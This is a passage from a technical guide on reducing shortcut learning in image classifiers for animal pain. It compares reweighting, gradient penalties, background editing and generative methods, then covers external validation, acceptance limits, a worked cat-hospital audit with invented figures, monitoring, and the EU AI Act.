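Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced with Waterbirds in 2019, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over the images i in group g

θ stands for the network's weights, ℓ for the loss on one image and n_g for the number of images in group g. In practice, training gives each group a share of the total weight. After each step, it multiplies each share by e^(η × the group's loss), where η is a step size, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Suppose four groups start with equal shares and have losses of 0.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.2. With η = 1, their shares become 0.15, 0.42, 0.28 and 0.15. Because the shares depend on each group's loss, a small group with a low loss gets little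 extra weight. This method also fails when the network memorises the training images, because the training loss can reach zero in every group.

Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, starts from a trained classifier. The developer collects images in which all groups are equally common and retrains only the last layer on them, keeping the other layers frozen. In a standard 50-layer network, the last layer uses 2,048 features, so the developer adjusts a few thousand weights instead of about 25 million. The images should be new to the network, since it may have memorised its training images. The method also assumes that the frozen layers already detect tightened eyelids, because the last layer can't recover information that they don't pass on.

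This step usually doesn't reduce average accuracy much. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that average accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training on four benchmarks, but worst-group accuracy sometimes varied substantially between set-ups.

Developers may need only a few group labels, but the class labels have to be right. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reweights the training images using a reference set that has group labels. With about 60 reference images, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 89.8%. With the full reference set, it was 90.9%, but it fell to 82.5% when 30% of the reference images had the wrong class label. Pain labels are estimates, so a pain classifier could lose accuracy in the same way.

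None of these methods can compensate for an empty group. If every animal in pain were in a blue cage, there would be no images of animals in pain in white cages to weight more heavily.

### Penalising sensitivity outside the target region

If the developer knows where the target feature is, the loss can include a penalty for relying on anything else. A method from 2017, called "right for the right reasons", does this with gradients:

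loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ × ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x)‖² + β × ‖θ‖²

The mask m is 1 for pixels outside the target region and 0 inside it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The middle term is therefore large when small changes to the background would change the score. The last term is weight decay with strength β.

The weighting term λ sets the trade-off between lower classification loss and smaller background gradients. If λ is 0, the penalty has no effect. If λ is too large, the network can reduce the penalty by becoming less sensitive to the whole image, including the face.

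The penalty can also improve the attention map without changing what the classifier uses, because a gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change to one image. In an invented example, the cage colour c runs from 0 for white to 1 for blue and adds 1/(1 + e^(−20(c − 0.5))) to the pain score. This term is almost 0 for a white cage and almost 1 for a blue one, so the cage colour strongly affects the score. But the curve is nearly flat at both ends, with a gradient of about 0.0009 at c = 1, so the penalty is close to zero and a gradient map shows almost nothing on the cage.

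Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this weakness by penalising the largest gradient anywhere near the image:

loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ × max ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ smaller than ε

Only the pixels outside the target region change. The search has to allow changes large enough to reach the steep part of the curve. In the cage example, an ε of 0.5 would reach the middle of the curve, where the gradient is 5, but an ε of 0.1 would reach only c = 0.9, where the gradient is still below 0.01.

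Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so the researchers tried three approximations: sampling random changes, searching with gradients, and calculating an upper bound on the maximum. These are their results on ISIC skin images and on photographs of plants, where "average" means the average over groups.

| Training | Skin, average | Skin, worst group | Plants, average | Plants, worst group |
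|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 51.7% | 70.8% | 52.5% |
| Original penalty | 72.5% | 63.0% | 74.5% | 64.8% |
| Random changes | 87.3% | 78.2% | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| Gradient search | 85.7% | 66.7% | 79.6% | 79.2% |
| Upper bound | 85.4% | 71.5% | 82.7% | 82.3% |

On the skin images, the original penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points but lowered average accuracy by more than nine. Ghitu and colleagues found that it made the network insensitive to both the lesion and its surroundings. The new versions avoided the loss in average accuracy, but none was best on both datasets. The results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points for the random version's worst-group accuracy on plants.

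The penalty can't help with a shortcut inside the target region, such as wet fur around the eyes. Developers also need outlines, although Ghitu and colleagues report that outlines for 20% of the training images can be enough.

### Training on edited images

If the developer can edit the cue, they can create the missing combinations. Roder and Schweighofer do this for backgrounds with Automated Background Swapping, which works in four steps:

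1. Mark which patches contain the object in a few hundred training images. For Waterbirds, they marked 287.
2. Train a small network on these to separate object from background in all the other images.
3. Cut out every object and fill the hole it leaves.
4. During training, paste randomly chosen objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds, varying the object's size, position and angle.

The finished classifier takes ordinary photographs, so segmentation errors can't spoil its predictions during use. The method doesn't need group labels. The program mixes the backgrounds by picking a class at random, then taking a background from an image of that class.

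They compared it with other methods on Waterbirds, using 50-layer networks already trained on other photographs. They repeated the comparison after removing every training image in which the bird did not appear against its usual background.

| Training | Worst group | Average | Worst group, no exceptions | Average, no exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 93.6% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
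| Group DRO | 82.2% | 94.8% | 27.6% | 65.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 94.3% | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| Older editing method with exact outlines | 85.7% | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
| Automated Background Swapping | Above 92.7% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

Last-layer retraining performed almost as well as background swapping when the training data included some exceptions to the shortcut. Without those exceptions, both methods that rely on groups did worse than ordinary training.

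Waterbirds suits this method unusually well because its makers pasted birds onto backgrounds to create it. The method's results on other data varied more. On the easiest of six tasks with generated pictures of dogs, its worst-group accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training and 93.3% for the older editing method. On generated pictures of vehicles, it raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%.

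Generic image distortions did not work as a substitute. When Roder and Schweighofer blended training images, pasted pieces of one into another and varied the colours, worst-group accuracy without exceptions fell from 33.4% to 15.9%. They suspect that the distortions strengthened the network's preference for the background.

Outlines that included some background with the bird did little harm, but outlines that missed the bird's edges lowered accuracy sharply, perhaps because pieces of bird stayed in the backgrounds. For pain images, a slightly loose outline that keeps the whole ear is therefore probably safer than a tight one.

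Attia and Mukherjee apply a similar idea to skin cancer with *CAMEO*, which repaints the skin around a lesion. It uses the classifier's attention maps to find the lesion, ignoring the corner where rulers usually appear, and replaces the rest with textured synthetic skin in one of six tones. When tiny amounts of noise change an image's attention map, CAMEO adds two repainted copies to the training set instead of one and chooses their tones from a wider range.

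They trained a network on 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions, with and without the repainted copies, and repeated each run five times. On 342 ordinary test images, average accuracy was 82.7% for the ordinary network, trained without the copies, and 83.6% for *CAMEO*, trained with them. Repainting the skin in the test images lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for the ordinary network and 2.1 points for *CAMEO*. In a separate test of one network of each kind on 150 lesions in six skin tones, repainting changed 19.8% of the ordinary network's classifications and 5.4% of *CAMEO*'s.

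The baselines suggest that the improvement came from breaking the link with the background, and that realistic skin tones were unnecessary. On the repainted images, a network trained with random backgrounds in other colours scored 81.6%, compared with 81.0% for the main *CAMEO* network. One trained to remove information about skin tone from its features scored 73.4%. An earlier version of *CAMEO* that filled the background with one flat colour scored 78.7% on ordinary images but only 56.4% on repainted ones, so the fill had probably become a new shortcut. Roder and Schweighofer lost only a few points with simple fills, but they filled only the hole left by the object and kept the rest of the real background.

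These results don't show that *CAMEO* is fairer to patients with dark skin. On 100 real images of darker skin, it scored 66% and the ordinary network scored 64%, a difference of two images. A network trained on all the original data, without balancing the two diagnoses, scored 82%. Among the 63 images most like the training data, *CAMEO*'s AUC was 0.68 and the ordinary network's was 0.80. Attia and Mukherjee's automatic measure of skin tone mostly picked up shadows, hair and dark lesions, so they report no accuracy for separate skin-tone groups, and the gap between groups remains unknown.

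Edits can also damage the target feature. If an editing program relaxes the eyelids while changing the light, but the image keeps its "pain" label, training teaches the classifier to ignore eyelids. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, calculates how many such errors a simplified linear classifier can tolerate. With one shortcut still present,

largest tolerable share of bad edits = (p − q) / (2p − 1)

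where p is how often the target feature matches the label and q is how often the remaining shortcut does. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.80, the limit is about 17%. If q is 0.90, it is under 6%. A developer should therefore check a random sample of the edited images by eye, especially when other shortcuts remain.

### Methods that need only the labels

A classifier that relies on a shortcut misclassifies the images that break the pattern, so its mistakes can replace group labels. *Just Train Twice*, a method from 2021, trains one model briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong. In the invented cage example, the first model would misclassify exactly the 50 exceptions, and multiplying their weight by 19 would give the same balance as full reweighting.

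The first model's errors don't exactly match the rare images where the shortcut fails. If the model trains for too long, it memorises those images and makes no mistakes on them. Blurred or wrongly labelled images also cause mistakes unrelated to the shortcut. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a first model's behaviour identifies the rare images. The size of the model's error on an image and its uncertainty about the image both did substantially better than random choice on five datasets. Another signal, how often the model learned an image and then forgot it, was less reliable. Its average precision, which is high when the rare images rank near the top, was 23.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 4.7% for random ranking. On MetaShift, a set of everyday photographs, it was 35.9%, compared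 with 30.4% for random ranking.

Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that choosing difficult images could produce a less biased training set without reliably producing a more robust classifier.

Generative classifiers don't require finding the rare images. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the image, while a generative classifier learns the probability of the image given each label, p(x | y), and chooses the label with the highest p(x | y) × p(y). Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify an image, they add random noise to it, have the model predict that noise once for each label, and choose the label with the smallest average error.

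An ordinary classifier can stop learning once it can predict the right answer from the cage, while a generative classifier has to model the whole picture, including the eyelids. Li and colleagues trained all their models from scratch and chose the settings without group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Blond hair, average | Blond hair, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
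| Ordinary training | 88.8% | 32.2% | 92.4% | 50.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 88.1% | 32.9% | 91.9% | 42.1% |
| Balancing the classes only | 90.8% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 68.9% |
| Generative classifier | 96.8% | 79.4% | 91.2% | 69.4% |

On the blond-hair task, where the shortcut is gender, balancing the classes did almost as well as the generative classifier. On Waterbirds, the generative classifier was far ahead, but the networks tested there had not been pretrained on other photographs. Last-layer retraining reached 90.7% in Roder and Schweighofer's comparison with a pretrained network, so comparing that score with the generative classifier's doesn't show which method is better.

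A generative classifier can still rely on a shortcut. In the cage example, white cages are 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely for animals without pain as for animals in pain. If tightened eyelids appear in 88% of animals in pain and 12% of the others, they are only about seven times as likely for animals in pain. A classifier that combined these ratios would output "no pain" for an animal with tight eyelids in a white cage. Learning both cues helps only if the target feature predicts the label more consistently than the shortcut does, and noisy pain labels may make the target feature less consistent.

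*Localized Shortcut Removal* (Müller, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) describes an older alternative for small, local cues. A second network, placed in front of the classifier, is trained to make the classifier fail by changing only a small part of each picture. When a coloured dot indicated the class in training, this method raised accuracy on clean test images from 28.5% to 70.5%, close to the 75.1% of a network trained without dots. With a text watermark across the whole image, accuracy rose less, from 52.4% to 61.0%. Müller and colleagues left backgrounds and lighting to future work. For chest X-rays, they relied on Grad-CAM maps, so their evidence there is weak.

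### Why removing one shortcut can expose another

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that a model may start relying on unknown shortcuts when developers remove the known ones. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi shows how a classifier's performance on some groups can get worse even if it doesn't learn to rely more on the remaining shortcut.

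In his linear model, each cue votes for a label, and the strength of its vote is the log-odds that it matches the label in training, log(p/(1 − p)). The classifier is right if the votes for the correct label outweigh the votes against it. Suppose the eyelids have a strength of 1.0, the cage 1.5 and the lighting 0.8, meaning they match the label about 73%, 82% and 69% of the time in training. This table shows the total vote for the correct label when the eyelids give the right answer.

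| What misleads the classifier | No shortcut removed | Lighting removed | Cage removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Cage | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| Lighting | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Both | −1.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

Removing the lighting makes the classifier fail on animals in the misleading cage, because the eyelids outweigh the cage only when combined with the lighting. The worst-case total still improves, from −1.3 to −0.5. Removing the cage instead makes every total positive, so the developer could keep the lighting. In this model, developers need to remove shortcuts, strongest first, only until the target feature outweighs the remaining ones combined.

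Alavi reports the same pattern in deep networks trained on synthetic and real images, where some groups got worse but the worst-group score did not fall. His procedure tests a list of possible edits, trains against those that change the scores most, and repeats until no edit changes the scores more than an irrelevant control edit does. With automatically generated edits, the procedure beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did less well than with exact edits.

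The developer should therefore repeat the altered-image tests after each round of retraining, for every known cue and for combinations of cues. A test that changes only the lighting would miss the new failures in the misleading cage.

### Choosing settings without group labels

Every method here has settings, such as λ or when to stop training. Developers usually pick the settings that give the highest average accuracy on validation images. If those images have the same shortcut as the training images, developers can end up picking settings that leave the classifier relying on the cage, because such a classifier scores higher on them.

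This may be one reason *Just Train Twice* barely improved on ordinary training in Li and colleagues' comparison. Researchers often avoid the problem in published results by using group labels at this stage. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chose the final version of every method by worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without group labels. A developer without those labels may not get the same results.

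Average accuracy can work when the validation images resemble the images the classifier will be used on. In that case, the optimal-transport method reached 89.3% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group without group labels, compared with 90.9% with them. A laboratory with only one blue cage and one white cage does not have such validation images.

Group labels don't fully solve the problem when the rare groups are very small. If the invented laboratory sets aside a fifth of its images for validation, only about five of those will show pain in white cages. If one version of the classifier is right on 60% of such images and another on 80%, the worse version will do at least as well as the better one on five independent images about 36% of the time. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found this effect in runs with 260 training points, where choosing settings by worst-group loss sometimes gave a higher worst-group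 loss than choosing them by total loss. With 26,000 points, choosing by worst-group loss worked as intended.

When the cue is easy to edit, the developer can make more validation images of the rare combinations, for example by pasting faces from the validation set onto backgrounds from the opposite class. The final test should still include real photographs, because a classifier trained on edited images may do well on edited validation images for the wrong reason.

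### Cost and average accuracy

The last column of this table gives the change in average accuracy relative to ordinary training. The figures come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Information needed | Extra computing | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group of every training image | Little | +1.2 points (Waterbirds) |
| Last-layer retraining | A small set with group labels | Very little | +0.7 (Waterbirds) |
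| Original gradient penalty | Outlines of the target region | Extra gradients at every step | −9.5 (skin) |
| Penalty on nearby gradients | Outlines of the target region | More than the original penalty | +3.4 to +5.3 (skin) |
| Automated Background Swapping | Rough outlines for a few hundred images | A detector and a filling program | +1.4 (Waterbirds) |
| *CAMEO* | Labels, and where rulers appear | Maps of the training images and a second training run | +0.9 (skin) |
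| Just Train Twice | Labels | A second training run | −0.7 (Waterbirds) |
| Generative classifier | Labels | Two to three days on one graphics processor, and many runs per new image | +8.0 (Waterbirds) |

Many of the gains in average accuracy are partly due to how the researchers measured it. The Waterbirds test set has far more exceptions than the training set, and the averages for the gradient penalties weight every group equally. As with masks, accuracy at the original laboratory will probably fall somewhat, which is acceptable if it rises elsewhere.

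Delzer and Bender compared methods under conditions closer to those of a small laboratory, with little data, very strong shortcuts and few images that break the shortcut, even in the validation set. Methods based on explanations generally did better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It generates images that change the classifier's answer and adds them to the training set to break the classifier's reliance on the shortcut. Bender also helped to develop that method, so an independent comparison would be useful. When the researchers replaced true group labels with groups found by clustering relevance maps, the clustering worked poorly for complex cues and very small groups.

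Last-layer retraining is a sensible first attempt for a pretrained classifier whose data include some exceptions to the shortcut, because it takes little compute and did well on Waterbirds. If the data contain no exceptions, the developer needs edited images or new photographs.

These comparisons used birds, dogs, vehicles, skin lesions and celebrity faces, so they don't show how much any of the methods would improve a pain classifier. In the nearest example on pain images, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan used averaged labels for faces edited to different skin tones, which removed only part of the difference between tones. Balancing only the labels can make a shortcut stronger. In Green and colleagues' shoulder-pain study, the extra pain images strengthened the link between gender and pain. Developers who rebalance pain data should therefore recalculate how well each record predicts the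 label before they retrain.

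## Deciding whether the classifier is fit for use

Most of the tests so far examine one cue or one group, using images from the same place as the training set. An external test changes many things at once, including cues that nobody thought to check. It also measures how well the classifier works somewhere new, which is what the person approving it most needs to know. It should therefore count more than any other single test.

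It should also come last, because a developer who adjusts the classifier after seeing the result no longer has an independent test.

### Shortcuts that both sites share

An external test can't reveal a shortcut that works at both the training site and the test site. If two animal hospitals both dim the lights in their recovery wards, a classifier that relies on dim light will do well at both and fail at a third that doesn't dim its lights.

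*AVPENet* describes a system that estimates pain from faces and sounds. Its developers trained it on recordings from two sites and tested it on recordings from a third. One team had coordinated the recordings at all three sites, using the same equipment and protocol. The developers therefore call this internal cross-validation, and say that a true external test would need data that other groups collected independently.

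The developer can find out which shortcuts an external test could expose by calculating phi between each recorded feature and the label at both sites. Suppose dim light has a phi of 0.61 at the training site and 0.05 at the external site. A classifier that relies on dim light will do worse at the external site. If wearing a plastic collar has a phi of 0.55 at one site and 0.50 at the other, the developer can learn almost nothing from the external score about whether the classifier relies on collars, because collars are about as strongly associated with the label at both sites. The developer then needs an altered-image test for the collar, or a third site where cats in pain don't wear one.

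### How pain classifiers have done on new data

Few researchers have tested pain classifiers externally. Huo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Application of AI in Multilevel Pain Assessment Using Facial Images*, reviewed 45 studies of programs that estimate pain levels from faces, and found that only three had tested on external data. In the pooled results of six studies, the programs detected 98% of pain cases and correctly cleared 98% of the others. But the reviewers judged that all 45 studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, so these figures are a poor guide to performance in a new hospital.

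Such scores can be misleading. Dai, Broekens and Truong (2019), in *Real-time pain detection in facial expressions for health robotics*, trained several models on the UNBC-McMaster shoulder-pain videos, then tested them on people posing in front of a camera. One model, which used only measurements of six facial movements, was 85% accurate on the videos, but in the live test it classified every moving face as in pain. The no-pain faces in its training set were neutral and still, so any movement predicted the pain label.

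The researchers then added thousands of emotional faces from an online collection as examples of "no pain". A convolutional network trained on this mixture was 97% accurate, but in live tests it classified every posed expression as "no pain", even expressions of pain. All its pain images came from the shoulder videos and all its no-pain images came from the online collection, so the source of an image predicted the label perfectly. Adding no-pain frames from the shoulder videos didn't help. The researchers concluded that the network had learned what pain looked like in those 25 patients.

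Only one model recognised posed pain, and it combined the movement measurements with emotional faces from a second collection. On videos of 20 volunteers from BioVid, the heat-pain collection, it flagged 57% of the clips with the strongest heat, but also 42% of the clips with no painful heat. Many of these volunteers kept their eyes shut for most of the recording, which may again explain some of the errors. The live trials were informal. Subject leakage probably explains part of the gap, because the researchers had not separated patients between the training and test data when they measured the 85%.

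In *Evaluating the Effectiveness, Generalizability, and Explainability of Video Swin Transformers*, Rau did keep the training and test patients separate. His best video transformer had an F1 score of 0.59 on the shoulder videos, but all his models struggled on BioVid. An attention map averaged over 100 correctly detected pain images centred on the eyes and nose, which looks reassuring. A shortcut could explain the poor results on BioVid, but so could the fact that volunteers can feel painful heat without showing it.

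The kind of pain can also change. *Sharing pain* (Broomé, Ask and colleagues, 2022) used the earlier videos of six horses in brief pain and videos of seven other horses with inflammation in a leg joint. The two sets of recordings were made four years apart in different countries. The table gives average F1 scores, where guessing would score about 50.

| Model | Brief pain, new horses | Joint pain, trained on brief pain | Joint pain, trained on joint pain |
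|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, trained from scratch | 73.5 | 56.3 | 49.5 |
| Network pretrained on videos of human actions | 76.1 | 52.6 | 52.2 |

The pretrained network did better than the other network on brief pain but worse on joint pain, so a developer who chose between them by their brief-pain scores would have picked the one that transferred less well.

Training on joint pain itself worked no better (last column), so shortcuts are a less likely explanation for the low transfer scores. The signs of pain were faint and intermittent, and the labels were noisy. Three raters had scored each horse before or after the filming, and the researchers counted any average score above zero as pain. When 27 veterinarians judged 25 five-second clips, their F1 score averaged 47.6, while the best run of the recurrent network scored 76.0. A good classifier can therefore fail an external test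 because the test's labels are poor, so the developer should check how closely trained raters agree on the labels.

One of the network's three false alarms came from the only clip with a person in view, and its Grad-CAM map partly marked that person. This is a reason to edit people out of the videos and run the test again, but one clip can't show that the network relies on people being in view.

More varied training data help, but a classifier still needs testing at each new site. In *Automatic pain face analysis in mice*, Andresen, Wöllhaf and colleagues trained a network on five sets of images that differed in strain, treatment, laboratory and camera set-up. It predicted the average grimace score, on a scale from 0 to 2, with a typical error (root mean square) of 0.26, which was smaller than the average human rater's. The errors were higher on a set left out of training. Accuracy had also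 fallen when the researchers tested their 2020 models on an unfamiliar procedure. They recommend training on all the sets together, and suggest that further training on some human-scored images from the new site may help.

### Setting limits before the test

The developer and the people who will use the classifier should agree on acceptance limits before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on a classifier will find it easy to decide that missing 18% of pain cases is acceptable. They need limits for at least four things:

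- missed pain overall
- missed pain in the worst group
- the rise in missed pain when the developer alters something unrelated to pain
- false alarms, because a classifier that always answers "pain" misses nothing

The first limit, on missed cases, depends on what happens after a miss and how well people do the job now. In a hypothetical hospital that treats 500 cats in pain each year, a limit of 15% would allow up to 75 missed cases. That may be acceptable if the classifier only prompts extra checks and nurses working alone miss 20%. It would be too many if a "no pain" answer meant that nobody looked at the cat again. The limit for altered images should be small, since changing the background doesn't change how much pain the cat is in, but it can't be zero because the editing itself causes some errors.

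The developer should compare each limit with the whole 95% interval. The classifier passes if the interval lies entirely on the acceptable side and fails if it lies entirely on the other. If the interval crosses the limit, the result is undecided, and the developer needs more cases.

Comparing groups takes more cases than most pain studies have. Suppose the classifier detects 90% of pain cases in one group and 80% in another. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the number of pain cases needed in each group is

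n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196

So each group needs about 196 independent pain cases. Telling 90% from 85% would take about 680 cases per group. If each subject supplies ten pain images whose results have a correlation of 0.3, the earlier correction for repeated images raises the 196 to about 725 images per group, which takes 73 subjects.

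### A worked audit

All the figures in this audit are invented. An animal hospital wants to photograph cats and have a classifier prompt a nurse to check any that seem to be in pain. In the collection table, two records have a phi above 0.5. Most of the cats in pain were in a ward with barred cages, while most of the others were in a consulting room, and many of the cats in pain wore a plastic collar after surgery.

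The developer assigns each cat to the training, validation or test set, and tests the classifier on one photograph of each of 300 cats, 150 in pain and 150 not. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Test | Result | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pain | 12 of 150, 8% (5% to 13%) | 15% | Pass |
| False alarms | 18 of 150, 12% (8% to 18%) | 25% | Pass |
| Missed pain in the consulting room | 9 of 30, 30% (17% to 48%) | 20% | Undecided |
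| Attribution ratio for the face | 2.1, against 1.3 for an edge detector and 1.1 with random weights | At least 0.5 above both | Pass |
| Opposite-class background | Missed pain rises by 22 points (15 to 29) | 8 points | Fail |
| Picture 40% brighter | Missed pain rises by 2 points (−1 to 5) | 8 points | Pass |
| Collar removed by inpainting | Missed pain rises by 1 point (−2 to 5) | 8 points | Pass |

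The classifier is not fit for use, although it is right on 270 of the 300 photographs (90%) and its attention maps centre on the face. It fails the background test because it missed 47 of the 150 cats in pain when their backgrounds were replaced with ones from the opposite class, compared with 14 when the new backgrounds came from the same class.

The background test should take precedence over the map because it measures how many answers change when only the background does, while the map only estimates influence. The two results are compatible. If the face fills 30% of the picture, a ratio of 2.1 means that 63% of the attribution is on the face. The other 37% could be enough to change the answer in close cases. Pasting alone doesn't explain the failure, because the classifier missed only 14 cats on same-class backgrounds.

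If the map had highlighted the cage bars but the classifier had passed the background test, the developer would still have given the test result more weight. The developer would then have edited out only the bars, in case swapping the whole background had hidden their effect.

The developer retrains the classifier on images of cats pasted onto random backgrounds and uses the validation cats to choose the settings. The first test cats have now influenced the design, so the hospital photographs 240 new cats in pain, half of them in each room, and 240 new cats that are not in pain. The developer waits until the new version passes on these cats before testing it at a second hospital, which has different rooms and cameras.

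| Test of the retrained version | Result | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pain | 22 of 240, 9% (6% to 13%) | 15% | Pass |
| False alarms | 36 of 240, 15% (11% to 20%) | 25% | Pass |
| Missed pain in the consulting room | 12 of 120, 10% (6% to 17%) | 20% | Pass |
| Opposite-class background | Missed pain rises by 2 points (−1 to 5) | 8 points | Pass |
| Picture 40% brighter | Missed pain rises by 3 points (0 to 6) | 8 points | Pass |
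| Collar removed by inpainting | Missed pain rises by 1 point (−1 to 3) | 8 points | Pass |
| Missed pain, second hospital | 19 of 200, 9.5% (6% to 14%) | 15% | Pass |
| False alarms, second hospital | 34 of 200, 17% (12% to 23%) | 25% | Pass |

In the ward, the retrained version misses 10 of 120 cats in pain, while the first version missed 3. The first version used the barred cages as a cue for pain. The retrained version no longer does, which makes it worse at detecting pain in the ward but better in the consulting room.

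The second hospital also puts collars on cats after surgery, so its results can't rule out a collar shortcut. The evidence against one comes from removing the collars and from adding them to cats without pain, which caused few new false alarms. The hospitals approve the classifier for prompting a nurse, but not for deciding that a cat needs no painkillers. Only four of the test cats had flat faces, so the approval excludes flat-faced breeds until someone tests the classifier on more of them.

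### What the report should state

Someone outside the project should be able to check the decision from the written report. It should contain:

- the collection table, with the link between each record and the label at every site
- how the developer split the subjects, and which decisions used which set
- the result of every altered-image test, including the control edits
- the attention-map scores, with the scores for random weights and an edge detector
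- missed pain and false alarms for each group, as counts with intervals
- the limits, and the date on which the team set them
- the cues and populations that nobody tested

Sturman and colleagues do the last of these for their mouse recording box.

El Othmani and Naouali (2026) provide examples of both good and bad reporting in *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning*. They trained a system on generated faces and body signals and reported its results under six kinds of disturbance, such as a covered lower face. They found no significant differences between demographic groups, but warned that with their smallest groups they had only a 58% to 65% chance of detecting a difference of the size they assumed.

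However, their main result for BioVid is internally inconsistent. They report an overall accuracy of 78.3%, but recognition rates of 85.0%, 78.0%, 81.6% and 88.3% for no, mild, moderate and severe pain. Overall accuracy is the average of those rates weighted by the number of cases in each class, so it could be as low as 78.3% only if more than nine in ten cases showed mild pain. With a table of raw counts, readers could work out which figures are wrong.

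### After a change of camera, room or population

An approval covers only the conditions the developer tested. When a hospital buys a new camera, staff can photograph the same cats with the old and new cameras within a few minutes and compare the scores. A new room needs the same comparison, using calm cats photographed in both the old and new rooms. A new population, such as another species or patients recovering from a different operation, needs its own test on labelled photographs against the original limits, because comparing cameras can't show whether signs of pain look the same in that population.

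To detect unannounced changes, such as a replaced lamp or a software update that compresses images more heavily, the hospital can track brightness, sharpness, the share of rejected images and the share that the classifier flags. If it normally flags 30% of 200 cats a week (invented numbers), the weekly figure would usually stay between about 24% and 36% by chance alone. A week at 45% needs an explanation, which may be that more cats were in pain.

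These figures can't show how much pain the classifier misses. To measure that, trained raters have to score a random sample of photographs without seeing the classifier's answers. The sample must include cats that the classifier labelled "no pain", since checking only the cats it flags would never reveal a miss. The raters should score the same photographs the classifier judged, because a flagged cat may have had painkillers by the time someone examines it.

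If the classifier breaches a limit, staff should go back to scoring by hand until the developer finds the cause. Retraining on local images may not solve the problem. When Broomé and colleagues retrained the last layer of their recurrent network on horses with joint pain, its average F1 score on other horses from that group fell from 56.3 to 54.0.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) regulates high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, which providers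 must state in the instructions for use, but it sets no numerical minimum. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and to 2 December 2027 for some other systems. Recital 18 explains that the Act's definition of emotion recognition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A classifier that detects only pain or drowsiness therefore falls outside the Act's rules on emotion recognition, but a pain classifier for patients can still be high-risk as a medical device.
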